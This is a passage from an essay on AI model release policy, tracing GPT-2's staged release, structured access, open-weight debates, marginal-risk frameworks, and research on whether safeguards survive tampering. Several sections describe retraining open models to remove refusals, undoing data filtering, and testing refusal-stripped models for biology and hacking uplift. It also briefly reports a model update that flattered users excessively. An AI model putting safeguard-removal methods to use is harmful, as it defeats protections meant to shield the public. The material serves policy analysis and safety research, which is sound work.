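Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also trained a model of that size and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, he explained that his version might not generate text well, but that releasing it would undermine his message about caution. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and most had kept their copies private. The appeal for restraint therefore worked on several groups, but one group's release still put a comparable model online.

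### Grover and the case for arming defenders

The Brown students adapted code from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study machine-written fake news. Its largest version matched GPT-2 in size and design but was trained on news articles. Given a headline, a date and the name of a website, Grover would write an article to fit. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) had it rewrite articles from propaganda sites. Readers rated the rewritten articles more trustworthy than the originals, with an average score of 2.42 out of 3, up from 2.19.

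The researchers then turned Grover into a detector. After training on 5,000 of Grover's articles, it distinguished such articles from human-written news 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of the other detectors. Zellers and colleagues concluded that a generator is the best defence against its own output, and that developers should therefore release strong generators.

Much of the gap came from size, however. The Grover detector that scored 92% had 1.5 billion weights, and none of its rivals had more than 355 million. With 355 million weights, Grover scored 79.5%, against 70.1% for the best rival. OpenAI then weakened the argument further by finding that a model not designed to write text could detect GPT-2's output better than a version of GPT-2 of equal capacity. If that holds generally, defenders may need plenty of samples from a generator more than they need the generator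 itself, and OpenAI had been publishing samples since May. Samples have limits, though, because OpenAI's detector did much worse on text produced with settings it hadn't trained on, and only someone who has the weights can try every setting.

Rowan Zellers gave a broader defence in *Why We Released Grover*, an article for The Gradient. He argued that the immediate danger was small because Grover was hard to steer without a lot of human work, that a serious propagandist could afford a better model because Grover had cost only $35,000 to build, and that researchers needed the weights to study attacks. The team put the smaller versions online but first shared the largest with more than 30 research teams, after checking everyone who applied, and made it public some months later. In practice, then, the best-known advocates of release and the best-known advocates of caution had done rather similar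 things. Zellers found the checks slow and disliked having made up the rules alone.

### What the experiment could show

Little misuse came to light before or after the full release. The delay may have helped people prepare, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to matter. The evidence doesn't show which, because no identical model was released all at once for comparison. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plans, but it set no threshold, so it is hard to say what result would have stopped the final release.

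Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later made many of the critics' points himself. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had come to pass, but mostly years later and with far better models. OpenAI hadn't listed the most disruptive use, which was churning out low-grade web pages for money. It had imagined an attacker as skilled as itself, but abuse became common only once chatbots made the technology easy for everyone to use. Clark also suspected that withholding GPT-2 led more people to copy it, some of them to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown students' stated reasons lend this some support.

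Clark estimated that training such a model had cost $50,000 to $100,000 in 2019 and $250 to $500 in 2024, and concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so quickly. On 31 January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced that he could train a GPT-2-grade model in three hours for about $73, according to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026). These figures show that withholding a model can't work forever, though a delay of a year or two may still be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

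OpenAI learned from the staged release how long agreements with partners take, how quickly copies appear, and how little laboratories know about one another's plans. But it had chosen its own examiners, who might worry about losing access if they reported something embarrassing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who should get early access.

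### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Both sides of the dispute borrowed language from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", and its critics replied that secrecy never keeps a system secure. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether lessons about software flaws apply to AI. The answer depends on how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

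An attacker gains only if two things are true: they can use what the researchers published, and they wouldn't have obtained it otherwise. Suppose that an attacker has a chance *a* of being able to use it and a chance *d* of getting it anyway. Treating the two as independent, the gain from publication is roughly

*a* × (1 − *d*)

In an invented example, a teenager might have *a* = 0.05 and *d* = 0, for a gain of 0.05. A state intelligence agency might have *a* = 1 and *d* = 0.95, which also gives 0.05. A competent criminal gang with *a* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1 gains 0.72. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific idea mostly helps experts who were close to finding it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help anyone who couldn't afford the training.

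A common argument for publishing is that sophisticated attackers will build the technology anyway, and they may, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that policy should also account for less sophisticated attackers. They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same result, because if every team reasons that way, they all publish. They suggest that researchers ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

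How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already know about the threat, whether a good defence exists, how many people will work on one, and how hard it is to put in place. These factors favour defenders when the threat is a software flaw, but less so when it is AI that imitates people.

| | Software flaw | AI that imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Some states might, but many others could use a published model without being able to build one |
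| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, within weeks | Sometimes; detectors make mistakes, and attackers can train against them |
| Can it reach everyone? | Often automatically, over the internet | Only slowly, if people must change their habits |
| Do defenders need the publication? | Often, to learn that the flaw exists | Less often, since large platforms employ their own AI researchers |

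In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices. Nobody can patch that trust, and most people wouldn't want to lose it, because it is useful. Screening every call for artificial speech would mean listening in on everybody.

Shevlane and Dafoe found a similar mismatch among locksmiths. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Publishing such flaws was normal in computer security, but the locksmiths were furious because the only complete fix was to replace the locks. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

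They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their analysis leaves out the other benefits of open science, which could outweigh the harm. The conclusion also depends on the kind of attack. If an AI system is dangerous because it finds flaws in software, defenders can patch those flaws, and the older rules for publishing software flaws fit much better.

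### Older rules for software flaws and flu viruses

Those rules took decades to settle. Some researchers used to publish every flaw immediately, because companies ignored private warnings. The usual compromise now is to tell the maker first and publish after a deadline, which gives the maker time to write a patch and a reason to hurry. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for such reports, set a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero team later chose 90 days. Gokaslan cited shorter delays of about a month to argue that OpenAI's nine-month delay was excessive. But OpenAI had nobody to notify and no patch to wait for, so it had no obvious release date. The delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, in 2026 was closer to the original purpose of disclosure deadlines.

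A dispute among biologists in 2011 was more like OpenAI's. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011 an American government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the results without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012. The following month, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, partly because public-health laboratories could use the details to watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses. The advisory board reversed its recommendation in March after seeing revised papers, though it was divided over Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

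An outside board reviewed the virologists' work, whereas OpenAI decided for itself what to withhold. The board's first plan was to share the withheld details only with people who had a legitimate need, but nobody had a workable system for doing that. Anyone who receives a written method can pass it on, but an AI developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy.

### Access without a copy

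OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering it through an online interface. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back. OpenAI reviewed what customers planned to build and could cut off their access, which it could not do to people who had downloaded GPT-2.

Toby Shevlane named this approach in *Structured Access* (2022). The developer has to control how people use the system and stop them from getting around those controls by altering the system or working out how to rebuild it. Keeping the model on the developer's own servers makes both easier. The LessWrong commenter who wanted trusted people to study an AGI in a controlled place in 2010 had a similar idea, but Shevlane's version could serve thousands of customers at once. It also allows options between full release and secrecy, since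 a developer can give most customers only the outputs and let selected researchers examine more.

A drawback of structured access is that the model may never become public. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full, but it never released GPT-3's weights. OpenAI said that an interface would make it easier to respond to misuse, and that the fees would help pay for its research. When a developer has both safety and commercial reasons for a policy, outsiders can't tell which led to it. They also have to trust the developer to enforce its rules fairly.

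The policy probably delayed public equivalents for longer than withholding GPT-2 had. The Brown students published their copy of GPT-2 after six months. Leahy, who had decided against publishing his, helped found EleutherAI in 2020, a volunteer group that set out to make an open equivalent of GPT-3. By early 2022 its largest model had 20 billion weights. BLOOM, the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could freely download, came out in July 2022, about two years after the interface opened. High training costs explain much of the difference, since $50,000 was no longer nearly enough for a student to train a copy.

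Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, arranged such choices on a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer chooses to describe | Google's PaLM, at first |
| Gradual or staged | More over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app | Midjourney, an image generator |
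| Cloud or programming interface | The ability to build the model into their own software | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | The weights, with code and detailed information about the data | BLOOM |

The scale is clearer than a choice between "open" and "closed", but staged release is hard to place on it because a staged model moves between levels. A developer may also lose control of that movement. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. The company had planned to publish them anyway, so it lost only preparation time, but the loss would have been much greater for a developer that planned to offer only the hosted service.

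BLOOM and Stable Diffusion also show that a model's place on the scale doesn't determine how widely people will use it. More than a thousand researchers worked on BLOOM, largely on a French public supercomputer, and published it with a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses, such as spreading falsehoods to hurt people. Its 176 billion weights take up 352 gigabytes at two bytes each, so few people could run it on their own machines. Stable Diffusion ran on a single video-game graphics card. It came with a filter to block sexual images, but users could switch it off. Clark lists easy-to-use programs built around Stable Diffusion among the tools that led to a rise in the abuse of synthetic images.

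## Downloadable weights and the test of marginal risk, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on sale, and said almost nothing about how it had built the model. That same month the weights of Meta's LLaMA models, which Meta had intended only for approved researchers, were spreading across the internet. Source code hardly mattered in either case, and people now argued about whether anyone should be able to download the weights. From 2024 many of them framed this debate in terms of marginal risk, meaning how much harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do.

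### GPT-4 and LLaMA

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model's test results, limitations and safety. OpenAI said that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the usual design for language models, trained to predict text and then adjusted using human feedback. It left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. OpenAI had published GPT-2's size and design in 2019 even while holding back its weights, but for GPT-4 it withheld both the weights and a detailed description.

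OpenAI planned to share more details with selected outsiders, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Everyone else had to guess how GPT-4 was designed. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) complained that the report lacked almost all the details needed to understand the design, and speculated that GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only part of its network for each piece of text.

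Meta tried a middle course with LLaMA. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), researchers could download the model's weights after filling in a form and accepting a non-commercial licence. Someone soon leaked them. The largest version had 65 billion weights, but the smallest had only 7 billion, and within weeks hobbyists had it running on laptops. In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to raise concerns about how Meta had released the models. In July Meta went further and published Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially.

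Meta gave out copies of the weights, so its form did not provide structured access, although it looked similar. Meta could choose who received the first copies, but it had no control over what those people did with them.

### What release changes

A developer that publishes weights can't recall the copies, see what people do with them, or stop a skilled user from retraining the model until its safeguards no longer work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the recall problem with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million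 times a month.

Some developers of open models accept this. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. The framework notes that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. It adds that a fix for an open model works only if users choose to install it.

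The same permanence also helps scientists. They can no longer repeat experiments on a closed model once the company retires it, as companies regularly do, but a downloaded model stays the same for as long as someone keeps a copy. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because people sometimes get around those models' safeguards too.

The size of the largest open models limits the danger somewhat, because running and retraining them takes a lot of hardware and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to be the main source of misuse. Their framework doesn't cover loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Loss of control most worried Yudkowsky and the commenter who argued that the hastiest party would launch first, but by 2026 people discussing open weights mostly worried about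 criminals, terrorists and hostile states.

### The case for withholding the most capable models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. (A "foundation model" is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.) Their argument was about models they expected in the near future. They thought existing models probably weren't capable enough for the most extreme harms, such as helping someone make a new biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They also agreed that open-source software had done a great deal of good, and that opening AI models had mostly done good too.

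Like Shevlane and Dafoe, Seger and colleagues expected publication to favour attackers more in AI than in ordinary software, especially as models became more capable. Attackers could remove safeguards, add new abilities, and learn about weaknesses they couldn't easily find from outside. Researchers take a long time to find a fault in a neural network and often can't repair it cleanly. When they do repair it, attackers have good reason to keep the old version.

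Seger and colleagues concluded that some models would be too risky to open, "at least initially", and that society might later become resilient enough for them to be safe. They asked developers to test how dangerous a model could become after someone altered it, and to consider staged release or special access for researchers and auditors. They also wanted governments to enforce these steps where necessary, for example through licences, liability or fines.

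This is persuasive about the direction of the risk, but it doesn't establish when a developer should stop. Seger and colleagues defined a highly capable model as one that performs a broad range of mental tasks well, often as well as a person or better. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download from January 2025, arguably already fitted that description.

### Kapoor and colleagues' six steps

Kapoor and colleagues, 25 researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, argued that most warnings about open models left out a necessary comparison with the search engines, image editors and closed models that criminals already had. To show that an open model is dangerous, a study has to show what the model adds to those tools. Several of the 25 worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but anyone can apply their test, and the results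 can count against open models.

The test has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues worked through it for two kinds of misuse, as things stood in early 2024.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what? | Hackers or states automate the search for flaws | People alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
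| 2. How much risk exists without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools exist; one bot made over 100,000 such images |
| 3. What defences exist already? | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same automated tools | Platforms can remove the images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. What do open models add? | No known case of successful malicious use | Users can tailor a model to one person, and real cases have caused clear harm |
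| 5. How easily can people defend against the addition? | Fairly easily, as AI also helps defenders, who know their own systems best | With difficulty, though platforms can act against models tailored for this purpose |
| 6. What is uncertain or assumed? | Defenders will keep the better tools and use them | Better safeguards on future models won't affect those already released |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

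The conclusion about software flaws depends heavily on its last assumption and applied to the models of early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues said it could change as models improved.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that criminals attempt a certain kind of online fraud 1,000 times a year. Without a language model, 100 of those attempts would fool an unprotected victim, and spam filters and banks stop 60% of those 100. A closed model helps the criminals who get past its safeguards, which raises the number of convincing attempts from 100 to 120. An open model, which nobody can monitor or withdraw, raises the number to 150.

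| Invented case | Attempts good enough to work | Successful frauds if defences stop 60% | Successful frauds if defences stop 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Closed model only | 120 | 48 | 36 |
| Closed and open models | 150 | 60 | 45 |

With current defences, criminals commit 60 frauds a year in a world with open models, and a campaigner could truthfully cite that total. But 40 of those frauds would happen without any language model, and another 8 would happen if only the closed model were available. The open model's marginal risk is therefore 20 frauds a year compared with no model, or 12 compared with a closed model.

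How better defences change the answer depends on whether the open model made them possible. If banks would have improved their filters anyway, the open model adds 45 − 36 = 9 frauds. If they needed an open model to study in order to build the better filters, publishing it reduces frauds from 48 to 45. The sixth step also matters. If the figure of 150 is a guess and the true figure could be anywhere from 120 to 200, the open model adds between 0 and 32 frauds with current defences.

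Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. They also acknowledged that the framework doesn't weigh the harm of a release against its benefits, can't deal with dangers that nobody has thought of, and can't make developers and social media companies act together.

The two papers disagreed less than the public argument suggested. Seger and colleagues wrote mainly about future models and Kapoor and colleagues about existing ones, and both groups wanted careful assessment before anyone made a decision. They differed over what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues wanted governments to avoid policies that burden open developers unless they could justify the burden. Seger and colleagues would let a developer withhold a model based on a forecast, because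 nobody can undo a release. Waiting keeps both options open, but people who would have used the model go without it, and a developer that waits for certainty may never release it.

### The missing baseline in biology

Biological weapons were the most frightening example in the debate, but the early studies of them had the weakest comparisons. In 2023 a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked volunteers to play people who wanted to obtain a pandemic virus. The volunteers questioned an ordinary version of Llama 2 and one without its safeguards. The version without safeguards gave some of them much of the information they sought. But no volunteers attempted the same task with only a search engine, so the study couldn't show how much the model had helped. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the study left out four of their six steps, including the existing risk and any evidence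 of marginal risk. They pointed out that accurate information about dangerous pathogens is already on the internet.

Two studies in early 2024 did include a comparison, one from the research organisation RAND and one from OpenAI. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of them internet access alone and others GPT-4 as well. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, and RAND found no significant difference either.

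These results supported the criticism of the earlier work, but they didn't prove that language models were harmless. A study of 100 people can easily miss a modest effect, and both studies tested the models of 2023. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its new ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Studies that find little marginal risk need to be repeated whenever the models improve.

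A lack of knowledge may also not be the main obstacle to an attack. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that the best point to intervene might be later, when an attacker has to turn information into a weapon. If so, better controls at that stage would protect people whether the information came from an open model, a closed model or a textbook.

### American and European policy

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. It judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to collect evidence about marginal risk, compare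 it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act.

The recommendation was a sensible response to the state of the research, as long as someone did the monitoring, but it was not binding. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI plan encouraged developers to publish open-weight models.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. A company that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the design, is exempt from some of these duties, mainly preparing technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. It must still publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright.

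The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. A developer can calculate this figure before release, which makes the rule easy to apply. But the figure indicates how capable a model is likely to be, not how much risk its release would add. The American recommendation was about marginal risk, while the European threshold is a rough measure of absolute risk, so a model could easily pass one test and fail the other.

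### DeepSeek-R1

The comparison changed on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Anyone could download its 671 billion weights and use them for almost any purpose, including commercial ones. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for American school students, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 the month before and hid most of the model's reasoning from customers. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning and published a paper explaining how it had trained the model, though it didn't release the training data.

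R1 was strong evidence that a leading developer of closed models can't count on a long lead. OpenAI had explained little about GPT-4 or o1, yet DeepSeek matched o1 on several tests within months. Secrecy may still have slowed DeepSeek, which might have matched o1 sooner with OpenAI's recipe. But every later developer of an open model could point to R1 and say that the world already had something similar.

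Outsiders quickly made use of the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best available. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and published the result. Many people would call that an improvement, but anyone who has the weights can choose which restrictions to keep, so someone else could remove R1's refusals to help with crimes.

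### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. Before release, it tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could. Other developers had usually reported how often their finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this refusal rate measures a version of the model that a determined attacker wouldn't use.

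OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. The retrained model refused close to 0% of them and kept its general ability. The researchers also trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI kept these versions private.

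According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" level of danger, which is a question of absolute risk. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, which is a question of marginal risk.

In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's four tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than an updated version of R1 that could also browse the web. The retrained model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

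Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved little. Every version failed every exercise in a simulated computer network unless it received hints, and so did o3. On professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached the High level in either field, and the company released it.

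Publishing these tests was an advance, and as late as August 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported retraining it this way before release. The tests have important limits. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't put back the biological texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training data, so a better-prepared attacker might have got further. On the other hand, they compared their retrained model with rival open models that they hadn't retrained, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself, on a product it wanted to release.

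Wallace and colleagues also warned that measuring marginal risk can hide a gradual increase in total risk. OpenAI's comparisons between successive versions of GPT-2 could hide the same kind of increase. In the invented fraud example, a release that raises the total from 60 frauds to 62 adds little. Ten such releases raise it to 80, twice the number in a world without language models, even though no single developer has failed the test. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

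### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Because users can remove a model's refusals, some researchers tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, identical except for their data and safeguards. For the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. For a less strict version, they passed some of the suspect documents to a second program and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

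The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as before on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after training, had usually given way within a few hundred steps of retraining, and often within a few dozen. The filtered models held out for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

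That is a big improvement, but 10,000 steps is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which comes to about $170 at the price of $5 per chip-hour that researchers used in a later study. The hard part for an attacker may be collecting the right texts, and nobody knows how hard that is.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still answer a question when given a passage that contained the answer, so a model with a search tool might find what its developer had left out. An additional safeguard made the model worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and access to the text. The study also measured dangerous ability only indirectly, using test questions that a person could answer without being close to able to make a weapon.

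OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the halving, and found no substantial difference in biology. The two studies don't really contradict each other, because halving the data on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything they could find. In doing so, they also threw away many harmless documents.

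### Whether protections survive tampering

Research in 2026 has mostly lowered expectations that open models can resist tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open models, five of them with extra defences against tampering, to nine kinds of attack. At least one kind worked on each model. After that attack, every model scored above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of how fully it helped with harmful requests, and kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. The models were small, with at most about 8 billion weights. The experiment tested refusals, so it doesn't show whether filtering works.

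*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) retested filtering on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. After a short retraining run, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the dangerous-biology questions used in the retraining, and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. The filtered model's apparent resistance to retraining disappeared when the researchers first applied a preparatory step that took little compute and left its answers unchanged. It then reached 69.3%. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

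They suggested that filtering may provide little or no resistance. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because it had three runs per condition and only 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study. But it shows that slow recovery in one test doesn't guarantee slow recovery in another.

Filtering has had similar trouble in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers left certain protein families out of the training data, and the models lost ability as intended. Further training on those families restored almost all of it. Recovery took more computing for larger models, but the researchers put the cost of one full retraining run at about $50.

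Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by combining filtering with a second technique. While a model learned from filtered text, they regularly trained it to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

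| Weights in the model | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The rising ratio is promising because most defences haven't become stronger as models grow. But two million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen long novels, which an attacker could process quickly. The largest of these models is also far smaller than R1, and nobody has shown that the trend continues in models of R1's size.

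The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of such protections as a key gap in the evidence. Until there is better evidence, a cautious developer has to assume that someone will remove them, and decide whether to publish based on what the model can do without them. Tse and colleagues, writing on behalf of a company that publishes its weights, accept much of this and say that developers of open models should treat dangerous abilities as a warning sign earlier than developers of closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI safety experts, goes a little further, warning that some models might enable acute misuse if developers release their weights, even with safeguards.

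## What reading code and weights has revealed

Anyone who can download a model can examine it as well as tamper with it. People who favour publication expect outsiders to find faults that the developers missed. The programmer Eric Raymond summed up this many-eyes argument as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Hibbard and Goertzel applied it to AGI.

The Thousand Brains Project, which is building a brain-inspired AI system called Monty, publishes its code and training data. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, a discussion on the project's forum, a team member said this was partly to let people find bugs and make Monty more secure. A sceptical participant objected that Monty isn't like Linux, because nobody can tell Linux to build a swarm of armed drones. This is a real limit on the security argument for publishing code, because finding bugs doesn't stop malicious people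 from using a program that works as they want.

### Many eyes in ordinary software

Reading code has a mixed record even at finding mistakes. OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. At the end of 2011, its developers added a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. The code never checked the stated length against the actual message. An attacker could send a single byte, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back whatever came next in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys.

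A reviewer missed the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, and it sat in public code for more than two years. An engineer at Google and a Finnish security company, which gave the bug its name, found it independently in spring 2014. About half a million secure websites were vulnerable, and someone used the bug to steal about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Few people had a reason to spend weeks reading the code, and OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

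The XZ Utils case of 2024 was a deliberate attack. XZ Utils is a compression tool that most Linux systems include, and a single tired volunteer maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements for about two years and became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Tan released versions with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's servers. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the packaged release, so someone who read the repository carefully could still have missed the backdoor.

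Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, before the most widely used Linux versions had adopted the new releases. The case supports arguments both for and against openness. Freund was lucky, and he was alerted by the program's behaviour rather than by reading its code. But he could inspect the program to find the cause, whereas a customer with a slow closed product might only have complained to the manufacturer. The project's openness also let a patient stranger gain access, although a company can hire a spy by mistake.

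### When AI models read the code

AI models have removed the shortage of readers for source code. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI models. Together, the flaws let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026) describes the underlying bug as a decade old. OpenAI said AI had found it before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). That is plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in this account, and an attacker who had quietly used the flaws wouldn't have announced it.

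The same models helped with the attack. Wiz, a security company that helped disclose the flaws, said that AI had made it much easier to turn the old bug into a working exploit. Word leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that such limits were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation.

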